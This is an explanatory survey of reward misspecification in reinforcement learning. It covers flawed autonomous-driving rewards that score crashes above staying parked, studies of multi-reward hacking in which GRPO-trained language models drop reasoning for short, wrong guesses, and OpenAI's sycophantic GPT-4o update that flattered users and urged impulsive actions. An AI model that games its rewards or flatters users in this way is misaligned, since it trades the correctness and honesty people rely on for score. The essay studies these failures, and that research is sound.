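The shaping terms in the 13 papers rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and staying in one lane. These habits are often good, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car should move away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the focus papers used shaping. None of them separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy, which potential-based shaping does.

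### One driving reward, term by term

In 2019, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used the sum of five terms as the reward for a simulated car that had to get through a roundabout.

| Term | Points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed v, in metres per second | The smaller of v and 10 − v, every 0.1 seconds | A stand-in for progress, with a limit on speed |
| Steering | −0.5 × (angle in radians)², every 0.1 seconds | Helps the car learn to drive smoothly |
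| Time | −0.1, every 0.1 seconds | States a goal: a short trip |
| Collision | −10, once | States a goal: safety |
| Leaving the lane | −1, once | States a goal: safe and lawful driving |

Knox and colleagues classify the steering term as shaping. Passengers care about being thrown sideways, not about the angle of the wheels, and a car has to steer to get through a roundabout. The term is too small to do much harm here. Steering at 0.3 radians subtracts 0.045 points per step, while driving at 5 metres per second adds 5.

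The speed term matters far more. At any speed up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h), each metre earns 10 points, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover the metre. The penalty for a collision is also 10 points, the same as the reward for driving one metre.

A collision also ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the trip. This gives the agent a strong reason to avoid crashing early in the trip and a weak one near the destination, even though a crash would harm a pedestrian just as much in either place. One metre from the end, the car loses only about 20 points by crashing, half of which it would have earned by driving that metre.

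### When a crash scores better than staying parked

Knox and colleagues compared two trips to check whether reward functions rank them as people would. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They presume that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test score the trip with the crash higher.

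The roundabout reward is one of the seven. On a trip of 125 metres at 5 metres per second, the car has earned 612.5 points by the halfway point, after subtracting the time penalty. It then loses 11 points for crashing and leaving its lane, so its total is 601.5. A car that stays parked loses 50 points before time runs out.

Another of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. On that scale, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The weight may have suited a damage scale with much larger numbers, in which case the error is in the units. On a one-kilometre trip, the crash earns about 501 points, compared with 0 for the parked car.

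A larger penalty would correct the order for this trip, but not for every trip. Subtracting another 600 points for a crash would be enough over one kilometre but too little over two, where the car earns about 1,000 points before it crashes. As long as every metre earns the same reward, any fixed penalty will be too small on a long enough trip.

All nine rewards rank a safe arrival above both the crash and the parked car, so an agent that can arrive safely gets more reward by doing so. These rankings therefore do not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. Ranking the crash above the parked car matters when the agent can't arrive safely, perhaps because a fallen tree blocks the road or because it can't yet drive well enough. It should then wait, but the reward may favour driving on.

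### How much risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that prefer the parked car may still accept too much risk. Any reward that ranks arrival above parking and parking above a crash has an indifference point. This is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying put are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. Isele and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, gave 1 point for getting across, subtracted 10 for a collision and subtracted 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres. The totals are then:

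- Arrival: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Waiting until the 20-second time limit: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83. The reward therefore favours crossing whenever the chance of a crash is below about 17%. A car at this level of risk would crash about once every 110 metres.

A longer time limit makes riskier crossings score better than waiting, and designers may have set the limit just to keep training short. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. Waiting out that limit loses 3 points instead of 1, so if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, it scores better on average than waiting for crash risks up to about 35%. With a limit of three and a half minutes, waiting would lose 10.5 points, and even a certain crash would score better.

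Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates acceptable under all nine rewards with those of human drivers. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashes about once per kilometre would be acceptable. That is roughly 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 and 17. The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 just to rule out cars that crash more often than the drunk teenagers, who crash in about one of every 100,000 crossings.

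Such a large penalty makes learning difficult. A new agent that crashes on half of its attempts averages −4.65 per attempt under the original reward, already worse than the −1 for waiting. With a penalty of 180,000, it would average about −90,000. The agent may then learn never to move and so get no practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

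The papers they reviewed dealt with the problem partly by keeping collision penalties low. Designers can therefore choose a weight they know is wrong because they want a reward that is easy to learn from.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and distances, and their human crash rates count only collisions reported to the police, which leaves out minor ones. One of the seven rewards that prefer the crash was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so they reveal little about the software in cars that carry passengers today. But the gaps are so large that more accurate assumptions would hardly close them.

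### Later reviews of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same problems in papers published as late as 2023. Many of the rewards simply add their terms together, and others use hand-tuned weights. Nine papers leave out comfort. None of the reviewed papers adapts its reward to context, such as bad weather or a change from motorway to city streets. These findings are not fully independent of Knox and colleagues' work, because the review includes several papers they had already criticised.

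Abouelazm and colleagues also describe conflicts within the safety term. A flat collision penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One paper avoided this by making the penalty 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. A collision at 1 metre per second then carries a penalty of 1,500 points, and one at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 100,500. Other designers penalise hard braking to make the ride comfortable, which discourages the car from braking hard when it needs to.

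Later work suggests that reward design has changed gradually, if at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current models typically still use a weighted sum. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real roads and proposes a term based on risk.

Checking a reward also remains laborious. Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical to search by hand for every kind of bad behaviour that a driving reward might encourage. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a score for how well the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. The paper warns that the score can mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

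### Train, watch, adjust, repeat

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the reward and train again until the car drives acceptably. If the car drives too slowly, they raise the weight on speed, and if it then clips the kerb, they raise the penalty for leaving the lane.

This can be a sensible way for designers to discover what they want. A designer who had never thought about tailgating may see the car do it and realise that the reward should discourage it. Knox and colleagues accept changes of this kind, as well as adjustments to a separate shaping reward. They object when designers change the statement of the task because one agent has trouble learning it. The final weights may then make up for one algorithm's weaknesses and cause trouble when somebody uses them with another.

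*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens. Of the 24 experts surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

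The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions, using the same learning algorithm with different settings, and ranked the functions by the agents' true success. Rankings under different discount factors were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12. One function produced at least four times as much success with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 functions, the correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So a designer who finds a good reward function by watching one agent learns little about how well it will work for another.

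Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the grid and choose an algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is rather broad, since the final choice might still have been better with the other two.

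A more worrying result is that 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some layouts. The usual cause was that they scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that the agent adds the scores up. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, and that being hungry but not thirsty was tolerable. He or she chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
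|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. On a successful trip, the agent takes about nine steps to the food at 0.3 points each, eats for ten steps at 1 point each and takes nine steps back while thirsty at −1 each. It earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, so it does better by never eating.

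Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for something other than the true measure, although every available algorithm could learn the task without those rewards. The study covered only one toy task and gave people an hour, so people working on real projects may catch more of these mistakes. But they have to choose far more than four numbers, and they seldom have a true measure to check them against.

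### Choosing what to watch

Trial and error reveals only the mistakes that show up in the situations designers test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method meant to improve the choice of situations. The method treats each reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward, not as a final statement of it. For example, many different true rewards might explain the weights a designer chose for an empty road. The method looks for a traffic scene in which the designer's next reward would most narrow down the possibilities, then asks the designer to revise the weights for that scene.

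They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. In a simplified simulator, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane, and the experts set weights on features such as speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. Over four rounds, the next scene came from the new method, a list of the most crowded scenes or a random draw. The researchers counted failures in fresh scenes using seven tests, such as whether the car collided, stopped or left the road. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest failures.

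Crowded scenes were less useful than one might expect, probably because earlier revisions had already addressed them. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The new method also found scenes in which the car passed all seven tests but narrowly missed an obstacle, and the experts rated these among the worst. The count of failures is therefore itself a proxy, and it doesn't capture tailgating. He and Dragan also assume that designers have a simulator or a large collection of realistic scenes to search, which may be the hardest part for a household robot.

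### Rewards written by language models

Because language models can write code, researchers have begun to automate the whole loop of writing, testing and revising reward functions. Eureka, a system from 2024, gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code. The model writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one. It keeps the reward whose agent did best, gives the model a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and prompts it for a better version.

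*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with its successors and shows one round of this process. A robot arm had to press a button, and the model wrote eight rewards, with terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. The success rates of the resulting agents ranged from 0% to 89%. All eight rewards were working programs that a knowledgeable person might have written, so much of the benefit comes from trying many candidates and discarding the bad ones. According to the paper, rewards from such systems typically do far better than human-written ones.

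The search has this form:

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

A(R) is the policy that training produces under the reward R, and F scores how well that policy does the task. The language model writes R, but somebody has to supply F. This is easy in the button task, because the arm either presses the button or doesn't. For a taxi, F would have to combine safety, speed and comfort, so whoever wrote it would face the same trade-offs as the designers of any other driving reward.

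Automation solves part of the problem. The system uses F only to compare trained agents, so F doesn't have to be easy to learn from. Designers could give collisions their full weight in F and let the search find a reward that an untrained agent can learn to drive from. But the search can still exploit anything F leaves out.

Some systems don't use a numerical score. RDA, from 2026, uses a model that can interpret images to judge from video frames how fully the agent completed the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a refined version that has no access to the benchmark's score, yet does better on it than five of the six earlier systems it was compared with. A written task description and a capable judge can therefore sometimes replace a formula.

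How well this works depends on whether success is visible. Two of the paper's researchers watched videos and rated how fully the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot arms handling objects, but at only 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoids. People can't easily judge from a video how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, and a model watching the same video will probably have the same difficulty.

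The benchmark scores can be wrong too. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, hand-written rewards define success at walking and crawling. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't caused by the training process, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards.

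An odd gait may be harmless, and some owners wouldn't mind a humanoid that hops if it gets where it needs to go. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch is a more serious case. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored badly on the benchmark's separate reward for patients' preferences.

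*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* proposes giving the judge measurements that a video can't show, such as speed and force, and making natural movement part of the objective. The small study of ratings suggests that natural movement will be the harder of the two to specify. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether an agent had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. A force sensor could measure how hard the scratching robot presses, but somebody would still have to decide how hard it may press to relieve an itch.

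## Language models trained on several rewards at once

When training a language model to solve mathematics problems, developers may reward brevity as well as correctness because long answers cost more to generate. A chatbot should be helpful without helping anyone do harm.

### How training combines the rewards

Many developers use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. A program scores every answer on each reward, adds up the scores, and compares each total r with the rest of the group:

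advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, and a group contains one answer of each of the four kinds. The short, correct answer has an advantage of 1.41 and the long, wrong one has an advantage of −1.41. The long, correct answer and the short, wrong one both have an advantage of 0, so training treats them as equally good.

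Combined rewards can work well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models on helpfulness and safety together. The reward penalises unsafe answers in proportion to the severity of the harm and gives credit for indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than the earlier model o3 on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

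### A model with two ways to answer

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) ask whether adding rewards together can undermine the most important one. They analyse a simplified learner that faces a single question and can seek correctness, seek brevity, or do something useless that earns no reward.

Each useful action gives an answer that is both correct and short with probability η (eta), called the compatibility. Otherwise, the brevity-seeking action gives a short, wrong answer, and the correctness-seeking action gives a long answer that is correct with probability ρ (rho). The table shows the case η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

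| | Seeking brevity | Seeking correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong and short | 90% | 0% |
| Correct and long | 0% | 81% |
| Wrong and long | 0% | 9% |
| Average reward, plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average reward, 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The plain sum ranks the brevity-seeking action first, although that action gives a wrong answer nine times out of ten. It leads by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, the chance that the correctness-seeking action earns nothing. This lead arises because trying to be brief always works, while trying to be correct sometimes fails. If the last row is the true reward, the sum is badly misspecified.

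Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up choosing brevity wherever training starts, provided that η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule for combining the two scores meets three conditions. The rule must be symmetric, meaning that it gives the same total if the scores swap places. It must also give more for one success than for none, and never less for two than for one. In one calculation with the figures above, the learner initially chooses correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5% of the time. Training first increases how often it chooses correctness, then shifts it to brevity, which reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates.

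The proof assumes that each reward is either 0 or 1, and it follows the average update, ignoring random variation in the model's answers. It also describes the eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to reach. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, reaching it from one unfavourable starting point takes a million updates, while the experiments below ran for 500 steps.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that brevity never fails. This assumption gives brevity the highest total reward, and the theorem shows that training finds the action with the highest reward. If correctness were the easier goal, a symmetric rule would favour correctness.

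In this model, the failure requires conflict between the two goals as well as a difference in how reliably the language model can achieve them. If η were 1, every serious answer would be both short and correct, and the two actions would receive the same reward. The need for conflict supports the link that Pan and colleagues draw between conflict and misspecification.

### What happened to correctness

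Li and colleagues then trained real language models, mainly two sizes of Qwen3, on mathematics and programming. In the main brevity experiment, answers under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) earned the brevity reward. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
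|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Reward only for answers both correct and short | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Models trained on the sum of the rewards stopped reasoning and guessed. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained this way answered "1" in eight tokens. The correct answer is 4. The score before training was low partly because the experiment's 512-token limit cut off many answers, so the fair comparison is with training on correctness alone. Compared with that, training on the sum lowered the pass@4 score by about two thirds.

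In the programming experiments, the extra reward was for fast programs. The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 32.5% of problems within four attempts when trained on correctness alone, but only 9.6% when trained on the sum of both rewards, because many of its programs were fast but wrong. Other experiments used extra rewards that nobody would want, such as one for negative answers to mathematics problems, which are correct only about 5% of the time. With that reward added, Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.5% of problems within four attempts, compared with 92.6% when trained on correctness alone.

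Rewarding brevity harmed some models more than others. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with a 512-token limit for short answers, alternated between reasoning and guessing. It ended with 57.9% of its answers correct, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within 128 tokens and kept much of its accuracy. Adding the rewards together therefore does less harm when the model can find a way to give answers that are both short and correct.

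### Making brevity depend on correctness

The last row of the table uses a gate, which withholds credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. With R_P for correctness and R_A for brevity, the reward is

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

The experiments set λ to 1, so a wrong answer receives a reward of 0, a long correct answer receives 0.5, and a short correct answer receives 1. In the two-action example, the brevity-seeking action receives 0.10 on average and the correctness-seeking action about 0.51. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with this reward converges to the correctness-seeking action from any starting point if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

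The half point for long, correct answers seems to be crucial. A reward given only to answers that were both correct and short also gave no credit for wrong guesses, but training on it led to nine-token answers. The model could probably guess correctly more often than it could fit a proof into 200 tokens, and it earned nothing for a long, correct solution.

The gate can still favour brevity at the expense of correctness. A model that always gives long, correct answers receives a reward of 0.5 per question, while one that gives short answers and gets 60% right averages 0.6. The proof doesn't cover this trade-off, because both actions in the simplified model have the same chance of being short and correct. The trade-off may partly explain why pass@4 was about 5 percentage points lower with the gate than with correctness alone.

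Someone also has to choose which reward controls the gate. Li and colleagues propose a test called anchor election. They briefly train a copy of the model on each reward alone, then select the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the model towards answers it would rarely have given before. The test selected correctness in every experiment. However, a reward that the model never earned would cause no change, so the test would select it even if it were worthless. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the test. The choice is harder when neither goal is secondary, as with helpfulness and safety, and Li and colleagues leave tasks with several primary goals to future work.

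### Why a smaller weight didn't prevent the collapse

An obvious remedy is to give brevity a smaller weight. This fails under GRPO for a mathematical reason. Suppose a hard problem produces eight wrong answers, two of them short, and brevity has weight w. The short answers earn w and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w. The advantage of a short answer is

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

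The weight w cancels, so training encourages the two short, wrong answers just as strongly when w is 0.001 as when it is 1. A low weight helps in groups that contain a correct answer, because that answer then stands out. But if a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. The model therefore keeps learning to be brief from hard problems, and it may carry the habit over to problems it could have solved.

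Li and colleagues tested a range of weights on Qwen3-1.7B for the reward for negative answers, rather than the brevity reward. Weights from 0.1 to 0.5 delayed the collapse by different amounts, but nearly all the answers always ended up negative, and only 2–3% were correct. For the brevity reward, they report only one reduced weight, 0.1, and the larger model still collapsed to nine-token answers. The smaller model's answers ended at 40 tokens instead of 9, which is consistent with a slower collapse, but its pass@4 was still only 0.202.

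Reweighting did work in one setting. Qwen3-4B, trained with a weight of 0.1 on negative answers, reached a pass@4 of 0.616, almost as high as when it was trained on correctness alone. The explanation above implies that reweighting would sometimes work, because a more capable model produces fewer groups without a correct answer. But a developer would have to find a new safe weight for each model and set of problems.

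A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight no longer cancels. In the two-action model, it favors correctness whenever the weight on brevity, relative to correctness, is below ρ. Li and colleagues trained language models with this variant only under equal weights, where it usually collapsed too, so they didn't test whether a small weight on brevity would prevent collapse when the weight doesn't cancel.

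### A new failure or a wrong weight?

Li and colleagues present multi-reward hacking as a distinct failure because it can happen when every individual reward is legitimate. They argue that correctness and brevity are both worth rewarding, and that the problem comes from combining them. They contrast this with the faulty or incomplete proxies that Pan and colleagues studied.

On another reading, this is ordinary misweighting. A plain sum counts a point of brevity the same as a point of correctness, but hardly anyone wants a wrong answer just because it is short. Equal weights are still a claim about importance, and if people did value the two equally, the brevity-seeking action in the table would be the right choice. In the same example, weighting correctness about 1.14 times as heavily as brevity is enough for GRPO to choose correctness. The paper also defines hacking by comparing the combined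 reward with a true reward, which likewise makes the combined reward the proxy.

The misweighting explanation is more convincing for the theorem and the equal-weight experiments than for the experiments with unequal weights, where it doesn't explain every failure. In one simulation, the two rewards are incompatible (η = 0), ρ is 0.2 and brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness. Seeking correctness then earns 200 times as much reward on average, yet GRPO still converges to brevity. The reward ranks the two actions correctly, so this failure comes from the training method and would occur even if the weights were exactly what people wanted.

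The brevity reward may also not be justified by itself, because people like short answers mainly when the answers are correct. A weighted sum gives brevity the same value whether or not the answer is correct. The gate makes the value of brevity depend on correctness, which may be a better reason to use it than the difficulty of finding a safe weight.

### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) changes how GRPO combines rewards, to keep rewards with widely varying scores from outweighing the others. In GRPO, if two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately before adding the results, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

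An experiment compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, GRPO raised this model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model judged the translations. It preferred MO-GRPO's to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and GRPO's to the original model's 35.6% of the time.

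*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, GRPO's loss of information. When two answers are scored on two rewards, GRPO gives them the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer met both goals in the second case. GDPO normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, so an answer that meets both goals gets twice the advantage of one that meets only one. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions to keep training stable. On a tool-calling task, a small Qwen model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and followed the required format more often.

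Giving all rewards equal influence is still a choice of weights. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle paths, warns that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort training when designers use a reward's scale to express its priority. Normalising each reward separately removes these differences in scale entirely unless designers add weights afterwards.

Normalising each reward separately can also magnify a rare behaviour. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the only short one is wrong. After normalisation, the short answer gets 2.65 for brevity and −1 for correctness, a total of 1.65. Each correct answer gets 1 for correctness and −0.38 for brevity, a total of 0.62. A plain sum of the original rewards would have scored them equally, so here normalising favours the wrong answer.

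This may be why Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO didn't prevent the collapse. Qwen3-4B trained with MO-GRPO had a pass@4 of 0.217, about the same as with the plain sum. Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but their calculations show that its result depends on compatibility. With ρ at 0.9 and the same starting point as before, it converges on brevity when η is 0.1 and on correctness when η is 0.2.

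Li and colleagues did not test GDPO. Liu and colleagues had tested it with a much looser length limit of 4,000 tokens, which leaves the model room to reason. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
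| GDPO, equal weights | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both goals, but with equal weights the model it trained was still less accurate than the original. In another run, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell, and correctness recovered only later. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

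Liu and colleagues used the gate in the last two rows in January 2026, nine months before the paper by Li and colleagues, and they credit earlier work for the idea. With equal weights, their version gives 0, 1 or 2 points and Li and colleagues' gives 0, 0.5 or 1, so GRPO treats the two identically. Li and colleagues added the theorem and the method for choosing which reward controls the gate. The gate also made weights more useful in the GDPO experiments. Once length counted only for correct answers, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

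### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and reported that the resulting update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company's first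 explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. An invented example shows how such changes can favor flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal. If user feedback alone adds 0.6 points to the flattering answer, or another change alone adds 0.5, the frank answer still wins. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, which testing them separately would not have revealed.

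OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward, from a small number of users who tried the model. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a test. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

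This is a plausible real case of conflicting rewards, since an answer that pleases someone today may be bad advice. It is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments are, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment, published no weights, and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. The ratings were also an imperfect measure of what users want, so the case combines a poor proxy with a change in the balance between rewards.

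In a later, mostly harmless case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures and was used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

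The goblin case shows that a reward meant for one style of answer can affect the others, though no conflict between goals is needed to explain it, because an answer can be nerdy without mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality.

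## Ways to specify objectives when goals conflict

OpenAI could remove the goblin reward only after someone had noticed the goblins. Designers can also act earlier, when they suspect that a reward is wrong but don't yet know how. The methods for acting early differ in what they require from designers and which errors they reduce.

| Method | What designers must supply | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
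| Keep the goals separate | A measure of each goal, and people to choose between results | Misweighting |
| Set limits | A measure and a threshold for each limited goal | Misweighting, and ontological errors they already know about |
| Treat the written reward as evidence | The reward, the environment they wrote it for and a range of possible true rewards | Omissions and scope errors that made no difference in training |
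| Penalise unusual behaviour | A proxy, a base policy and a strength for the penalty | All three types, if exploiting the error takes unusual behaviour |
| Prepare for the worst plausible reward | A proxy, a base policy and an assumed correlation | All three types, if the assumption holds |
| Revise the reward repeatedly | Regular attention, an off switch and a sense of what matters most now | Omitted goals, once someone notices them |

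None of these methods can supply a goal that nobody has named. Suppose the delivery robot's designers forgot that a robot waiting on a narrow pavement blocks people in wheelchairs. Some methods might still make the robot block fewer people, but others would make no difference.

### Choosing between outcomes

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each goal and produces a set of policies. In the simplest version, engineers train one policy for each of many sets of weights. They discard any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, and show people how the remaining policies perform on each goal. The weights only generate options, so nobody has to justify a particular trade-off between goals before seeing its results.

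*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant program that has to book a flight for its owner, Alice. It can choose between four flights, each of which is best for some value of her time.

| Price | Duration | Best if Alice values an hour at |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6 | 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
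| $9 | 1 hour | More than $3 |

Alice can probably pick a flight from this list more easily than she can put a price on an hour. The same may be true of a patient choosing between insulin policies that differ in risk and cost. Vamplew and colleagues recommended this approach on design grounds but did not test whether it helps people make better choices.

The approach takes much more work as goals are added. If engineers vary the weights in steps of a tenth, they need 11 policies for two goals, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. They can save work by training a single policy that takes the weights as an input, but somebody still has to compare the results. Weighted sums also miss any outcomes on non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

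Keeping goals separate can correct bad weights but not bad measurements. If Pan and colleagues' traffic agent had received separate rewards for average speed and smooth driving, the policies to choose from might still have included the one that parks cars on the slip road. Someone who saw only the scores might choose that policy, even though anyone who watched the traffic would reject it.

The separate rewards can be learned instead of written by hand. A common way to learn a reward is to show people two runs, ask which is better and fit a single reward function to the answers. Someone comparing a fast, risky run with a slow, safe one may be unable to choose, and researchers often discard such pairs. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people label these pairs "incomparable" and treat the label as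 a sign that goals conflict.

Their model gives each run a separate score on each of k goals. If δ is the list of differences between two runs' scores, each possible answer gets a rating:

| Answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| The first run is better | Half the sum of δ |
| The second run is better | Minus half the sum of δ |
| They are equally good | α |
| They are incomparable | γ√k × (standard deviation of δ) + β |

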